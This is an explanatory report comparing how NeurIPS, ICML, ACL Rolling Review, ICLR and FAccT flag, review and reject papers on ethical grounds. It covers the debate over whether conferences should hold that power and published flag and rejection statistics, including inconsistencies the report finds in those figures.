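NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. Authors and technical reviewers see the ethics reviews without the ethics reviewers' names. If a paper is accepted, its technical reviews become public automatically, but its authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews.

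The 2024 guidelines say this is meant to "minimize exposure risks", but don't specify who or what might be exposed. There is a good case for protecting authors, since a flag is only one person's unconfirmed concern, and a public label could damage the reputation of a doctoral student whose paper turned out to be fine.

A reader of the published voice-copying paper could not tell whether ethics reviewers had warned about fraud, because a missing ethics review can mean either that nobody flagged the paper or that the authors kept the review private. Authors with the most critical ethics reviews have the most reason to withhold them, so the published reviews are unlikely to be representative.

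### ICML lets the area chair filter

ICML asks more of a reviewer who flags a paper. On its 2026 form, ICML requires a detailed explanation of the concern and asks what expertise the ethics reviewer should have. Reviewers can select more than one of these areas:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate potential applications and impact
- responsible research practice, such as ethics approval
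- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity
- other

ICML's ethics policy gives examples for most of these areas. It lists weapons research under inappropriate applications, papers that rely on personally identifiable information under privacy and security, and copyright and the European Union's AI Act under legal compliance. A reviewer of the voice-copying paper could reasonably select all three areas.

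The area chair then sorts the papers. ICML asks area chairs to choose one of four options for every paper, including those nobody has flagged:

- No action necessary, because there is no ethical concern or it is too minor or too loosely connected to the paper.
- Area chair involvement, because the reviewers and authors are already dealing with the issue or the area chair can manage it.
- Ethics review needed, because the issue is not being addressed and the area chair cannot manage it, or because the area chair wants advice.
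- Integrity review needed, which sends suspected plagiarism and similar cases to the program chairs.

As an example of a flag to dismiss, ICML describes one on a purely theoretical paper whose result could help with something harmful but equally with many other things. Dismissing such flags spares ethics reviewers a lot of speculation. But area chairs oversee technical reviews, and the area chair for the voice-copying paper may know far more about speech models than about consent or fraud. ICML relies on area chairs to recognise when they need help, much as the NeurIPS datasets track relies on its reviewers to do so.

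If the area chair asks for an ethics review, the paper normally gets two, from people with relevant expertise. ICML tries to deliver them while authors can still respond, which in 2026 meant by April 7. When the ethics reviewers find reasonable ways to reduce the harm, the area chair must work with the authors to make sure they adopt them. NeurIPS doesn't give its area chairs as clear a duty.

If the ethics reviewers think a problem can't be fixed, one of the ethics chairs acts as a third reviewer and recommends what to do. The program chairs decide, with input from the ethics chair and the area chair.

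### ACL Rolling Review lets ethics chairs filter

At ACL Rolling Review, ethics specialists sort the flagged papers. Its ethics chairs, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), explain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that action editors, who do much the same job as area chairs, can flag a paper early in the process, and reviewers can flag it when they read it closely. Both have to justify the flag. Like the NeurIPS datasets track, the service asks reviewers to raise a copyright or consent problem directly with the authors unless it needs a deeper look.

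According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, OpenReview emails all the ethics chairs whenever someone flags a paper, and one of them takes responsibility for it. That chair reads the justification for the flag, and perhaps the abstract or part of the paper, then decides whether the paper needs a full review. If it doesn't, the chair can leave a note telling the authors and the person who flagged it that someone has checked.

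The chairs track flags largely by hand, copying them into a shared spreadsheet. Flags arrive almost daily, with surges around deadlines. The chairs have to watch for papers that several people have flagged and for flags that reviewers remove after realising they ticked the box by accident. The recommendations are that conferences set aside at least two to three weeks for ethics review and stop accepting flags after a fixed date.

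Each paper that passes this check needs only one ethics review, and each ethics reviewer takes two to four papers. Individual conferences can ask for more. For the 2025 ACL conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of two ethics reviewers per paper where possible and a pool of at least 150 reviewers. The ethics chairs aimed to sort flags within 48 hours and to send their recommendations to the program chairs at least 48 hours before authors learned the results. This schedule could leave program chairs only two days to weigh a recommendation to reject a paper they had planned to accept.

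ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* are also stricter about what an ethics review should contain. The reviewer looks for "substantial" issues, meaning an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. For each one, the reviewer should identify the relevant part of the ACL code and suggest how the authors could address it. One sample review concerns a paper whose authors used a false account to collect private posts from a website and released them with usernames attached. The ethics reviewer cites the code's provisions on authorised access and privacy, then asks the authors to document any permission they had and explain how they will remove personal information. The guidelines also include an example of a poor review, which gives the authors little to act on because it only predicts that a paper "will lead to biases in how medical diagnoses are made".

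ACL also differs from NeurIPS on who may reject a paper on ethical grounds. It recommends that ethics committees not discourage ordinary reviewers and area chairs from doing so, because it wants ethics to become part of the standard review. At NeurIPS, only the program chairs have an explicit power to reject papers for this reason. ACL's approach avoids leaving ethics entirely to specialists, but it also means that a paper can be rejected on ethical grounds without an ethics specialist having read it.

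The recommendations also warn that reviewers' employers or governments might put pressure on them, and suggest giving papers to ethics reviewers from another country. This would limit the pressure but not remove it.

### ICLR relies on its program chairs

At ICLR, every technical reviewer completes a short Code of Ethics report along with the review. For the 2026 conference, ICLR asked reviewers whether the paper might violate the Code and, if so, why. Reviewers had until November 26, 2025 to raise concerns. The area chair then worked with the program chairs and an ethics board to resolve each case. ICLR gave its senior area chairs a timeline with no separate period for ethics review and told them to take any ethics questions to the program chairs.

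ICLR's most detailed account of how it divides this work is still from 2023. Program chairs handled papers on potentially biased models if nobody had deployed the model and there was no immediate harm, as well as human-subject studies with no obvious risks. They sent more serious or difficult cases to the Ethics Committee. If authors appeared to have no right to use their data, the paper went to senior organisers and ICLR's lawyers. Publishing these rules lets authors see who will handle their case, though ICLR may have changed them since.

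ICLR is also much more public than NeurIPS. It published reviews for the 2027 conference on October 29, 2026, before the decisions due on December 9, and any logged-in reader could comment during the discussion period. Authors who encounter a possible violation of the Code are supposed to tell the area chair privately. Withdrawing a paper does not remove an embarrassing discussion, because ICLR keeps withdrawn papers online and immediately reveals their authors' names.

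Authors at ICLR can upload revised papers during the public discussion. The voice-copying team could add a section on removing recordings and ask the reviewers to read it before the decision, whereas at NeurIPS the team could only promise to write one.

Reviewers at ICLR are supposed to stay anonymous, but ICLR (2026) reported that someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the 2026 conference's discussion period and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers reset the scores, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. NeurIPS, ICML and ACL Rolling Review also use OpenReview, so a similar leak could expose a volunteer who had recommended against a paper on ethical grounds.

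### The venues compared

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a smaller venue for research on the social effects of computing, also relies on its program chairs. They study each flagged paper to confirm the concern, then decide whether to bring in reviewers with relevant expertise (FAccT, 2026).

| Venue | Who flags | Who checks the flag first | Who gives ethics advice | Who decides |
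|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Technical reviewers and area chairs | No separate check in the main-track rules | Ethics reviewers | Program chairs, if the rejection is on ethical grounds |
| ICML 2026 | Technical reviewers | Area chair | Two ethics reviewers, plus an ethics chair if the problem seems beyond repair | Program chairs |
| ACL Rolling Review | Reviewers and action editors | Ethics chairs | Usually one ethics reviewer | The conference's area chairs and program chairs |
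| ICLR 2026 | Technical reviewers | Area chair and program chairs | Ethics board | Area chair and program chairs, with the ethics board |
| FAccT 2026 | Reviewers | Program chairs | Additional expert reviewers, if needed | Program chairs |

A paper that no technical reviewer flags has fewer chances of reaching an ethics specialist. ICML's area chairs must still record a judgment on it, and NeurIPS's area chairs are supposed to flag problems the reviewers missed. When ICLR's program chairs and senior area chairs met to compare decisions in 2023, they also discussed unflagged papers that raised ethical concerns. In each case, the people looking for missed problems are also running the technical review, and they have to look when they are busiest.

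## When may a conference reject a sound paper on ethical grounds?

NeurIPS may reject work that violates its Code of Ethics, but says it does so only in extreme cases, which it does not define. The Code lists two grounds for outright refusal, a few requirements and many harms for authors to consider. ICML's guidelines list no grounds for refusal. Neither conference names biological, chemical or cyber capabilities as a reason to reject a paper. Researchers have argued since 2020 about whether conferences should have the power to reject papers on ethical grounds.

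### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

NeurIPS prints the Code in its 2026 handbook and arranges it by subject. Provisions are more or less binding depending on their wording, which ranges from "we do not accept" to "should consider". The main provisions fall into three groups.

| Force | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Refused | Research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal; work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity |
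| Required | At least the local minimum wage for crowdworkers; the institution's own procedures for research on human participants, such as IRB review, or an informal equivalent where none exist; compliance with dataset licences; no datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them; consent from the people in a new dataset, or an explanation of why the authors could not get it |
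| To consider, disclose or reduce | Injury or death from use or misuse; security flaws and accidents; discrimination; fraud, harassment and impersonation; environmental damage; bias in models and data; safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse |

The rule against weapons research is narrow because it depends on the research's primary goal, which reviewers mostly learn from the authors. A team that trains drones to recognise targets could say its goal is to spare civilians, and a reviewer would struggle to disprove it.

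The rule against work that "facilitates illegal activity" is too broad to apply literally. It would cover the voice-copying model, since criminals could use it for fraud. NeurIPS presumably doesn't intend that, because elsewhere in the Code it only asks authors to say whether their approach could help with theft, fraud or impersonation. But NeurIPS doesn't explain how direct the help must be for it to refuse a paper.

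NeurIPS "strongly discourages" work that could deny people rights such as privacy or free speech, and it tells authors that surveillance should not be used to predict gender, race or sexuality. Both provisions go further than asking authors to consider an issue, but it is unclear whether they are grounds for rejection, because NeurIPS does not say that it will refuse such work.

The requirements are the easiest part of the Code to apply. NeurIPS links to a list of withdrawn datasets, so a reviewer can check whether a paper used one, and the authors may be able to repeat the experiments on other data. A request to consider something is much harder to violate. If the voice-copying team writes a frank page about fraud, it has done what NeurIPS asks on that subject, however serious the fraud might be.

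NeurIPS goes further for models with a high risk of misuse, saying that authors should release them "with necessary safeguards". However, this is one of several measures it proposes, and its only example is requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. The voice-copying team's usage agreement would already satisfy that.

Another measure on the same list conflicts with the safeguards. NeurIPS wants every submission to include enough information for others to reproduce the results. Authors can provide a description instead of the model itself, so the voice-copying team could comply while keeping its model private. But a description detailed enough for researchers to rebuild the model would also let criminals with the same skills rebuild it.

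### How serious a violation has to be

NeurIPS gives three different thresholds for rejection. In the Code, it reserves the right to reject work that violates the Code, without specifying how serious the violation must be. The handbook's passage on ethics review limits rejection to extreme cases, and the call for ethics reviewers refers to submissions that have "grossly violated" the Code. A team that paid its crowdworkers slightly less than the minimum wage has violated the Code, but surely not grossly, so whether it risks rejection depends on which passage the program chairs follow.

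NeurIPS has also been inconsistent about who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Its 2023 guidelines reserved such decisions "exclusively" for area chairs, acting on the ethics reviewers' recommendations, whereas its 2026 handbook gives them to the program chairs. A few program chairs can apply one standard to the whole conference more easily than hundreds of area chairs can.

The penalties in the handbook's version of the Code also fit poorly with the promise that ethics review is not punitive. They include sanctions at future conferences and "informing the colluding parties home institutions". The mention of colluding parties suggests that someone copied the list from the rules on misconduct. The version on the NeurIPS website omits these penalties, and the only consequence it states is that NeurIPS may reject the work.

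### Methods and applications

Most machine learning papers describe general methods, and the harm usually comes from what someone later does with them. NeurIPS acknowledged this in its 2023 reviewer guidelines and added that harm often results from the combined progress of many papers, so it is hard to blame any one of them. The guidelines give reviewers different advice for different kinds of paper.

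Sometimes the method itself raises an ethical problem. A new adversarial attack, which makes a model fail by giving it specially designed inputs, could help malicious people. NeurIPS expects authors to offer defences or other ways to reduce the risk, as is standard in computer security.

In other papers, only the demonstration is a problem. If the authors test a general image classifier by sorting faces by ethnicity, NeurIPS suggests that they classify birds instead and still mention the potential misuse. This keeps the conference from presenting ethnicity classification as an ordinary research task, but it does little to prevent misuse, because anyone can train the published method on faces.

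The hardest papers to judge are those whose contribution cannot be separated from a questionable use. NeurIPS gives the example of reconstructing a person's face from a recording of their speech, and asks reviewers to examine whether the scientific merits "really outweigh the potential ethical harms". The voice-copying paper probably belongs here too, since its authors can't demonstrate voice copying on birds. A reviewer would have to compare the benefit to people who have lost their voices with the harm from more convincing fraud, and NeurIPS offers no method for this. NeurIPS still goes further than Hecht and colleagues originally proposed, since they would have published such a paper even if its harms outweighed its benefits.

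### ICML's guidelines

In its 2026 research ethics guidelines, ICML mostly asks authors to discuss risks and show that they followed the applicable rules. Authors who study human subjects should provide evidence that they followed their institution's procedures or were exempt. Those who use personal data should make reasonable efforts to prevent anyone from identifying individuals from the results.

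ICML's policy has become less demanding. In an earlier version, ICML expected authors to discuss possible mitigations whenever their work carried risks. By 2025, it only "strongly encouraged" them to propose mitigations, and had added that they need not comprehensively address speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

The change is clearest for weapons research. ICML once required papers on weapons to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks. In 2026, they should still discuss the risks thoughtfully, but they "may also suggest" recommendations where appropriate. A paper whose main goal is a deadlier weapon would violate the NeurIPS Code, but it could apparently comply with ICML's rules by discussing the dangers well.

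ICML's exemption for "unforeseeable or speculative" uses is reasonable for someone who proves a theorem about optimisation. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a powerful general-purpose model, whose most serious misuse may be foreseeable even though its developers built it for something else. Those developers should not be able to rely on it for foreseeable misuse. But authors are the first to judge whether a misuse is speculative, and they have an interest in deciding that it is.

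ICML is more specific about the European Union's AI Act. It tells authors that they are responsible for complying with the Act where it applies, and lists eight kinds of AI system that the Act bans, with some exceptions:

- systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people subliminally or deceptively
- systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
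- systems that classify people by their behaviour or personality and lead to unfavourable treatment
- systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime from their personality
- systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- systems that infer emotions in workplaces or schools
- systems that infer traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data
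- systems that collect biometric data in real time in public places for law enforcement

The list is mainly a guide to which subjects reviewers should examine more closely. ICML does not say that it will reject papers about the systems on it. A team might study emotion recognition in classrooms to show that it doesn't work, and rejecting that paper because the Act bans schools from using the technology would make little sense.

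ICML's research ethics guidelines also do not mention rejection for any other ethical problem. In its separate *Peer-review Ethics* policy, ICML says it may desk-reject papers that break the rules in that policy, the call for papers or the author instructions, but it does not mention the research ethics guidelines. ICML can still reject a paper on ethical grounds in other ways. The 2026 review form gives unaddressed ethical considerations as one example of a reason for the lowest score, and the program chairs decide what to do about problems that ethics reviewers think cannot be fixed. ICML therefore has much the same power as NeurIPS, but gives authors less warning of what could lead to rejection.

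### Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities

NeurIPS mentions biochemical weapons only in passing. In its 2023 reviewer guidelines, it notes that researchers have shown that machine learning methods for drug discovery can also help design such weapons, and it gives this as an example of technology that people can misuse or modify "to produce contradictory results". The Code lists an article on the same subject under further reading. NeurIPS does not tell reviewers what to do with a paper that describes such a method.

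A reviewer who wanted to reject a drug-discovery paper because its method could also help make chemical weapons would have to interpret a general rule broadly. The weapons clause would not apply, because the primary goal of the work would be to find drugs. The clause on illegal activity fits better, since making chemical weapons is illegal almost everywhere, but a reading broad enough to cover a drug-discovery method would also cover much ordinary research.

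The provisions on security have a similar gap. NeurIPS asks authors who expose a flaw in a system to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, which normally means reporting the flaw privately before publishing. This works when a paper exposes one flaw in one product. NeurIPS has no rule for a paper about an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws in thousands of products, which have no single owner to notify.

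ICML lists weapons under human rights, and the only example in its "Privacy and Security" category concerns personal data. None of the eight banned practices involves pathogens, chemicals or hacking. A reviewer at either conference can still flag a paper on these subjects, but no rule clearly calls for rejecting it.

### Domingos's objection

Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known case against rejecting papers on ethical grounds in December 2020, just after the pilot. In tweets reported by GeekWire, he called it "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias and since when scientific conferences had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers".

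The networking conferences described earlier had been judging the ethics of papers for years, though they did not judge the possible effects of a finished technology.

Domingos developed his argument in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), but got some facts wrong. He wrote that NeurIPS required most papers to undergo review by an ethics board, when only thirteen had reached the ethics reviewers. He also complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on social goods and evils. But NeurIPS (2020) explained in its FAQ that the exemption for theoretical papers also covered work so general that its authors foresaw no particular application.

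Domingos also quoted the rule selectively. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) allowed rejection for "ethical considerations" and gave two examples: work that creates or reinforces unfair bias, and work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". He left out the second example, which few of his readers would have objected to. He also left out the words "ethical considerations", even though they would have helped his case by showing that NeurIPS had set no limit on the grounds for rejection.

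He mainly argued that algorithms cannot be biased, any more than the formula *y = ax + b* can, so "debiasing" them means adding a political bias. In the blog post *Retired computer science professor argues…*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) replied that if *x* is biased, then *ax + b* is too. For example, a formula that predicts crime from arrest records will reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest.

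But Gelman thought Domingos was half right. Whether something is biased depends on the model and the situation, and trying to remove bias can make things worse. This suggests a better objection than Domingos's. If experts disagree about what counts as unfair bias, a conference that can reject papers for it has a lot of discretion to enforce its organisers' opinions. That would be a problem even if every algorithm were as biased as its critics believe.

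Some people on the other side of the debate expected ethics rules to have drastic effects. Joe Redmon co-created the object-detection system YOLO and gave up computer vision research because of its possible harms. In the debate over impact statements earlier that year, VentureBeat reported, he said that virtually no facial recognition research would be published if people took its broader impact seriously, and he evidently approved of that outcome. A researcher in that field could reasonably have worried about a reviewer who shared Redmon's view and had no published standard to follow.

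NeurIPS has since removed the wording that Domingos attacked. Under the 2026 Code, authors should consider suspected biases and inspect their models and data for them, but NeurIPS no longer lists unfair bias as a specific ground for rejection. The program chairs could still decide that a biased system was an extreme case, and outsiders would have little way of knowing how they reached that decision.

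### The replies

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, replied to Domingos on Twitter. According to GeekWire, she wrote that people like him dismissed all qualitative work as a slippery slope because they lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in it. She argued that qualitative methods are rigorous and that ethical assessment can be "generalizable and sustainable".

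The following year's figures give her claim some support. In 2021, two ethics reviewers who read the same flagged paper disagreed in about a quarter of cases on whether it had any ethical issue, judging from the percentages published by Bengio and colleagues. If they had been guessing, they would have disagreed about half the time. Their judgments were far from arbitrary, but a conference should be reluctant to reject a paper on one ethics reviewer's judgment alone when a second would quite often see no problem.

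Most of the other replies defended considering the ethical impact of research, which Domingos had not clearly opposed. The leaders of his former department wrote that none of us should be "absolved from considering" that impact, but added that potential harm does not necessarily negate a project's value. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called considering ethical impact "absolutely essential," though he shared Domingos's concerns about online attacks and hostility to open debate. Nathan Colaner, who teaches AI ethics at Seattle University, saw no legitimate debate about whether algorithms are neutral, but thought it was still unclear whether human or algorithmic bias is worse.

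All of them could have held these views and still opposed rejecting papers on ethical grounds. Domingos complained in his essay, with some justification, that his critics had treated his argument as a denial that any ethical considerations were valid. But he also made careful discussion less likely by referring to "deranged" activists, and the argument soon moved to the conference's change of name and Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

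Domingos's charge of ideological bias is much weaker against some parts of the Code than others. People of very different politics can agree on whether a team used a withdrawn dataset, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a surveillance method will do more harm than good. His charge is strongest against rejections based on that second kind of judgment.

### Norms or penalties

The organisers of ethics review have mostly avoided defending the power to reject. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their goal was "not to police submissions", almost a direct answer to Domingos. They still rejected one main-track paper that year, because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final deadline.

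The 2022 ethics review chairs, Luccioni and colleagues, wanted norms that would "guide and educate" researchers about harms and dual use, rather than penalise authors for technically important work. They thought reviewers should keep focusing on technical merit, and did not want to burden authors unnecessarily with rigid ethical protocols.

There are good reasons to educate authors rather than penalize them. Many have no training in research ethics, and a student who learns why a dataset is a problem will probably choose a better one next time. Penalties could also make authors less candid about the risks of their work. And it is unfair to punish people for breaking a norm that the field has not yet agreed on. Several of the issues reviewers argued about in 2022 had no agreed norm, including whether researchers may train models on data from public repositories.

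Education works less well on authors who understand the problem and don't care. Conditional acceptance, for instance, gives authors a reason to remove a problematic dataset only because the conference will otherwise reject their paper. NeurIPS seems to have recognised this, since the Code it adopted a few months later contained firm requirements as well as advice. Yet in 2023 it told reviewers that ethics should "guide, not limit scientific discovery and advancement", which is hard to reconcile with a rule against weapons research, since such a rule does limit science.

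### Different countries, different rules

Luccioni and colleagues also reported that reviewers had asked how a conference could treat authors fairly when laws and ethical standards differ between countries. The clause on illegal activity raises this problem because NeurIPS doesn't say which country's law applies.

Using a tool to get around internet censorship is a crime in some countries, so a strict reader could say that a paper presenting such a tool facilitates illegal activity. But the NeurIPS Code also requires additional information from authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations, including violations of free expression. Researchers who built the tool could presumably use this provision to explain themselves, although NeurIPS does not say that it overrides a refusal.

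In 2023, NeurIPS told reviewers to ask whether authors had confirmed that they complied with their own country's copyright law. Authors did not have to follow other countries' laws, so NeurIPS could accept a dataset from a team in one country and object to the same dataset from a team in another.

Double-blind review makes the rule even harder to apply. Reviewers don't know where the authors work, so they cannot look up the relevant law and must rely on what the authors disclose. ICML has the same difficulty with the AI Act. A reviewer of an anonymous paper on detecting students' emotions cannot tell whether the team plans to test its system in Paris, where the Act applies, or in a country that permits such testing.

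A conference that relied entirely on local law would also have to accept some very harmful work. A government might legally use cameras to identify members of an ethnic minority, and researchers there could truthfully report that they had broken no law. A reviewer could still object by citing NeurIPS's statement that surveillance should not be used to predict race, which does not depend on local law. The 2024 advice to take cultural context into account is sensible for offensive language or images, but NeurIPS added that a concern "may not be a worldwide issue", and a reviewer could use that to excuse the ethnic surveillance.

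## How many papers have been flagged, conditionally accepted or rejected?

Technical reviewers at NeurIPS flagged between about 3% and 5.5% of submissions in each year for which the conference has published figures. Rejections on ethical grounds are much rarer. NeurIPS has reported six, all from 2020 and 2021, and one of those was only partly about ethics. It has published no count of rejections or conditional acceptances for the four conferences from 2022 to 2025.

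### NeurIPS year by year

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Conditional acceptances | Ethics rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | Not published (13 received ethics reviews) | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%), plus 10 datasets papers | 105 | 8 | 1, plus 1 datasets paper partly on ethics |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 (4.6%) or 474 (4.4%) | 128 | Not published | Not published |
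| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | Not published | Not published |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | Not published | Not published |
| 2025 | 23,570 | Not published | 641 | Not published | Not published |

The submission totals for 2020 and 2021 cover only the main track, and the later ones include the datasets track. The 2020 total comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For 2025, the table adds the 21,575 main track submissions to the 1,995 datasets submissions in NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

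The most complete figures are from 2020, when NeurIPS rejected four of the thirteen papers that received ethics reviews and conditionally accepted seven. The other two were presumably accepted without conditions or rejected for other reasons. According to the program chairs' statement, reproduced in *The Ethics Board*, some of the seven teams had to revise their broader impact sections thoroughly, and others had to make changes such as removing problematic datasets. The area chair checked the final version of each paper before its acceptance became unconditional.

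*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. This contradicts the program chairs' statement, which attributes the four rejections to "ethical considerations". Liu and colleagues may have meant the narrower promise not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement.

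In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 main-track papers. Bengio and colleagues report that 202 of these received two ethics reviews and 48 received one, which leaves about 15 with none. The program chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight met their conditions.

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, or about 42, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. At the overall rate, about 25 more flagged papers would have been accepted, but the program chairs attributed only one rejection to ethics. Weaker papers may explain some of the gap, because reviewers sometimes flagged work they disliked for other reasons. But an area chair could also have rejected a borderline paper partly because of an ethical problem, and NeurIPS would have recorded an ordinary rejection. The true number of ethics rejections may therefore be higher than the published one.

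NeurIPS does not appear to have published flag counts or outcomes for 2025 or 2026. It published its 2023 figures in December of that year, so the 2026 ones may still appear. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers beside the main track's 21,575 submissions, but those reviewers probably served the datasets track too, because the same fact sheet's count of 240 senior area chairs is the sum of 199 from the main track and 41 from the datasets track. If reviewers flagged papers at the 2024 rate, the two tracks would have produced about 1,300 flags. With two reviews per paper, each ethics reviewer would have had about four papers to read, within the limit of five that NeurIPS set for 2026.

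### Why the years are hard to compare

The 2020 figures cover only papers that had strong technical reviews. From 2021, ethics reviewers were supposed to read every flagged paper, including the many that NeurIPS was going to reject anyway. Comparing four rejections among 13 papers with one among 265 therefore exaggerates the change. A fairer comparison for 2021 would count only the papers otherwise heading for acceptance, which were the 42 or so accepted and the one the program chairs rejected. On that basis, the rejection rate fell from about 31% to about 2%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the organisers became more lenient when they decided that ethics review should be educational.

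A change to the review form may account for part of the lower flag rate in 2023. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and Luccioni and colleagues counted more than 112 main-track papers with an unexplained flag. In 2023, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers who flagged a paper to select at least one area of concern, which probably discouraged some careless flags.

The totals also include suspected misconduct. There were 47 flags for research integrity, which covers plagiarism, in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 63 in 2023, or roughly one flagged main-track paper in six. NeurIPS was already passing such cases to the program chairs by 2022, but it still counted them in the totals. The organisers also used keyword searches in 2021 and 2022 to find papers that reviewers should have flagged, but they have not published how many they found.

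The 2023 ethics chairs were pleased that the flag rate had fallen. They took this, along with the lower rate in the datasets track, as a sign that NeurIPS authors and other researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A lower rate could equally mean that reviewers were missing more problems or had become choosier about what to flag. The rate reached its highest published level in 2024, which by the chairs' reasoning would mean that researchers were taking ethics much less seriously.

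NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports 958 flagged papers that year, nearly twice as many as in 2023, although submissions grew by less than a third. Papers in the datasets track are flagged more often, and the track grew from 7% to 10% of submissions, but this explains little of the increase. If reviewers had flagged papers in each track at the 2023 rates, they would have flagged about 700. The other 250 or so must come from reviewers flagging more readily, more papers deserving it, or a change in procedure. NeurIPS had slightly fewer ethics reviewers than in 2023, and two reviews per flagged paper would have meant about five papers for each reviewer.

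### Conflicting figures for 2022 and 2023

NeurIPS has published two sets of flag counts for 2022. In November 2022, Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 flags in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, their successors gave the 2022 counts as 362 and 112. Neither group explained the difference. Moving papers between tracks could not alone account for it, because the main track lost 57 flags and the datasets track gained only 31. The organisers may have removed plagiarism cases or flags that reviewers had withdrawn, but that would not explain the increase in the datasets count.

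The choice of set makes little difference to the overall rate, which is 4.6% with the first and 4.4% with the second. It matters more for the datasets track, where reviewers flagged 18% of submissions according to the first set and 25% according to the second. In 2023, they flagged 11%. The rate fell either way, but NeurIPS compared 2023 with the 25% figure, which made the improvement look larger.

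NeurIPS also seems to have calculated all the percentages in its 2023 report using the previous year's total of 362 flagged papers instead of the correct total of 395. For example, reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, which the report gives as 33.7% of flagged papers. That is 122 divided by 362, and the correct figure is 30.9%.

The report's main finding about subject matter was that concerns about bias came up at nearly three times the previous year's rate. With the correct total, the rate was about 2.4 times as high. Some of that increase must come from the new form. In 2022, reviewers selected no area for 80 papers and "I don't know" for 38, but the 2023 form removed both options.

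There are smaller discrepancies too. Bengio and colleagues give the number of papers flagged in 2021 as 265 in one place and 264 in another, and NeurIPS has published both 976 and 987 as the number of datasets submissions in 2023. These differences don't affect any conclusion, but together with the larger conflicts they suggest that nobody maintains a single set of figures from year to year.

### ICLR and ICML

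According to ICLR's official figures for 2023, the program chairs went through 190 flagged papers, just under 4% of submissions, and the Ethics Committee discussed at least 20 in detail. ICLR accepted five papers conditionally, which it described as a new experiment. It accepted the remaining papers after their authors clarified matters, or rejected them on technical merit. This implies that ICLR rejected no papers on ethical grounds. However, the chairs gave priority to papers with better scores, so they may not have settled the ethical questions about some of the weaker ones.

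ICLR's reviews are public, so outsiders can also count the flags. Nishi and colleagues searched the reviews for ticked ethics boxes and found 2,498 flagged submissions between 2022 and 2026, with the annual number rising from 107 to 1,100. Most of that increase came from growth in the conference, but the share of submissions flagged also rose, from about 3.1% to 5.6%, much like the increase at NeurIPS. These percentages use submission counts from Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference statistics. Its *Venue Summary* lists 3,422 submissions for 2022, and its *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 19,809 for 2026.

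ICLR presumably accepted about 26% of the flagged papers, since the other 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. It accepted 32% of all submissions in 2022 and 27% in 2026. Flagged papers were therefore accepted only a little less often than average, and the gap was much smaller than at NeurIPS in 2021. Nishi and colleagues did not count how many of the rejections were related to ethics.

ICML does not appear to have published any figures on ethics flags, although its reviewers can raise them on much the same form. It does publish figures on other kinds of enforcement. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers desk-rejected 497 papers because authors who were also reviewers had broken the rules on using language models in reviews. The organisers later corrected the number of reviewers involved and added an estimate of the chance that they had accused anyone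 wrongly.

ICML could publish more useful ethics figures than any other conference, because its area chairs already choose one of four options for every paper. The totals for each option would show how many flags the chairs dismiss and would separate ethics concerns from misconduct.

### The language-processing conferences

The ACL's ethics chairs keep a shared table of figures to help their successors estimate the workload. These are the conferences for which ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* gives numbers:

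| Conference | Flagged | Received ethics review | Listed as conditional acceptances | Listed as ethics rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | Not given |
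| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are inconsistent because the chairs sometimes entered the ethics committee's recommendation and sometimes the conference's decision. The EMNLP 2021 row must contain an error, since it lists 145 papers as conditionally accepted after ethics review but only 76 as reviewed. Someone may have swapped the two numbers.

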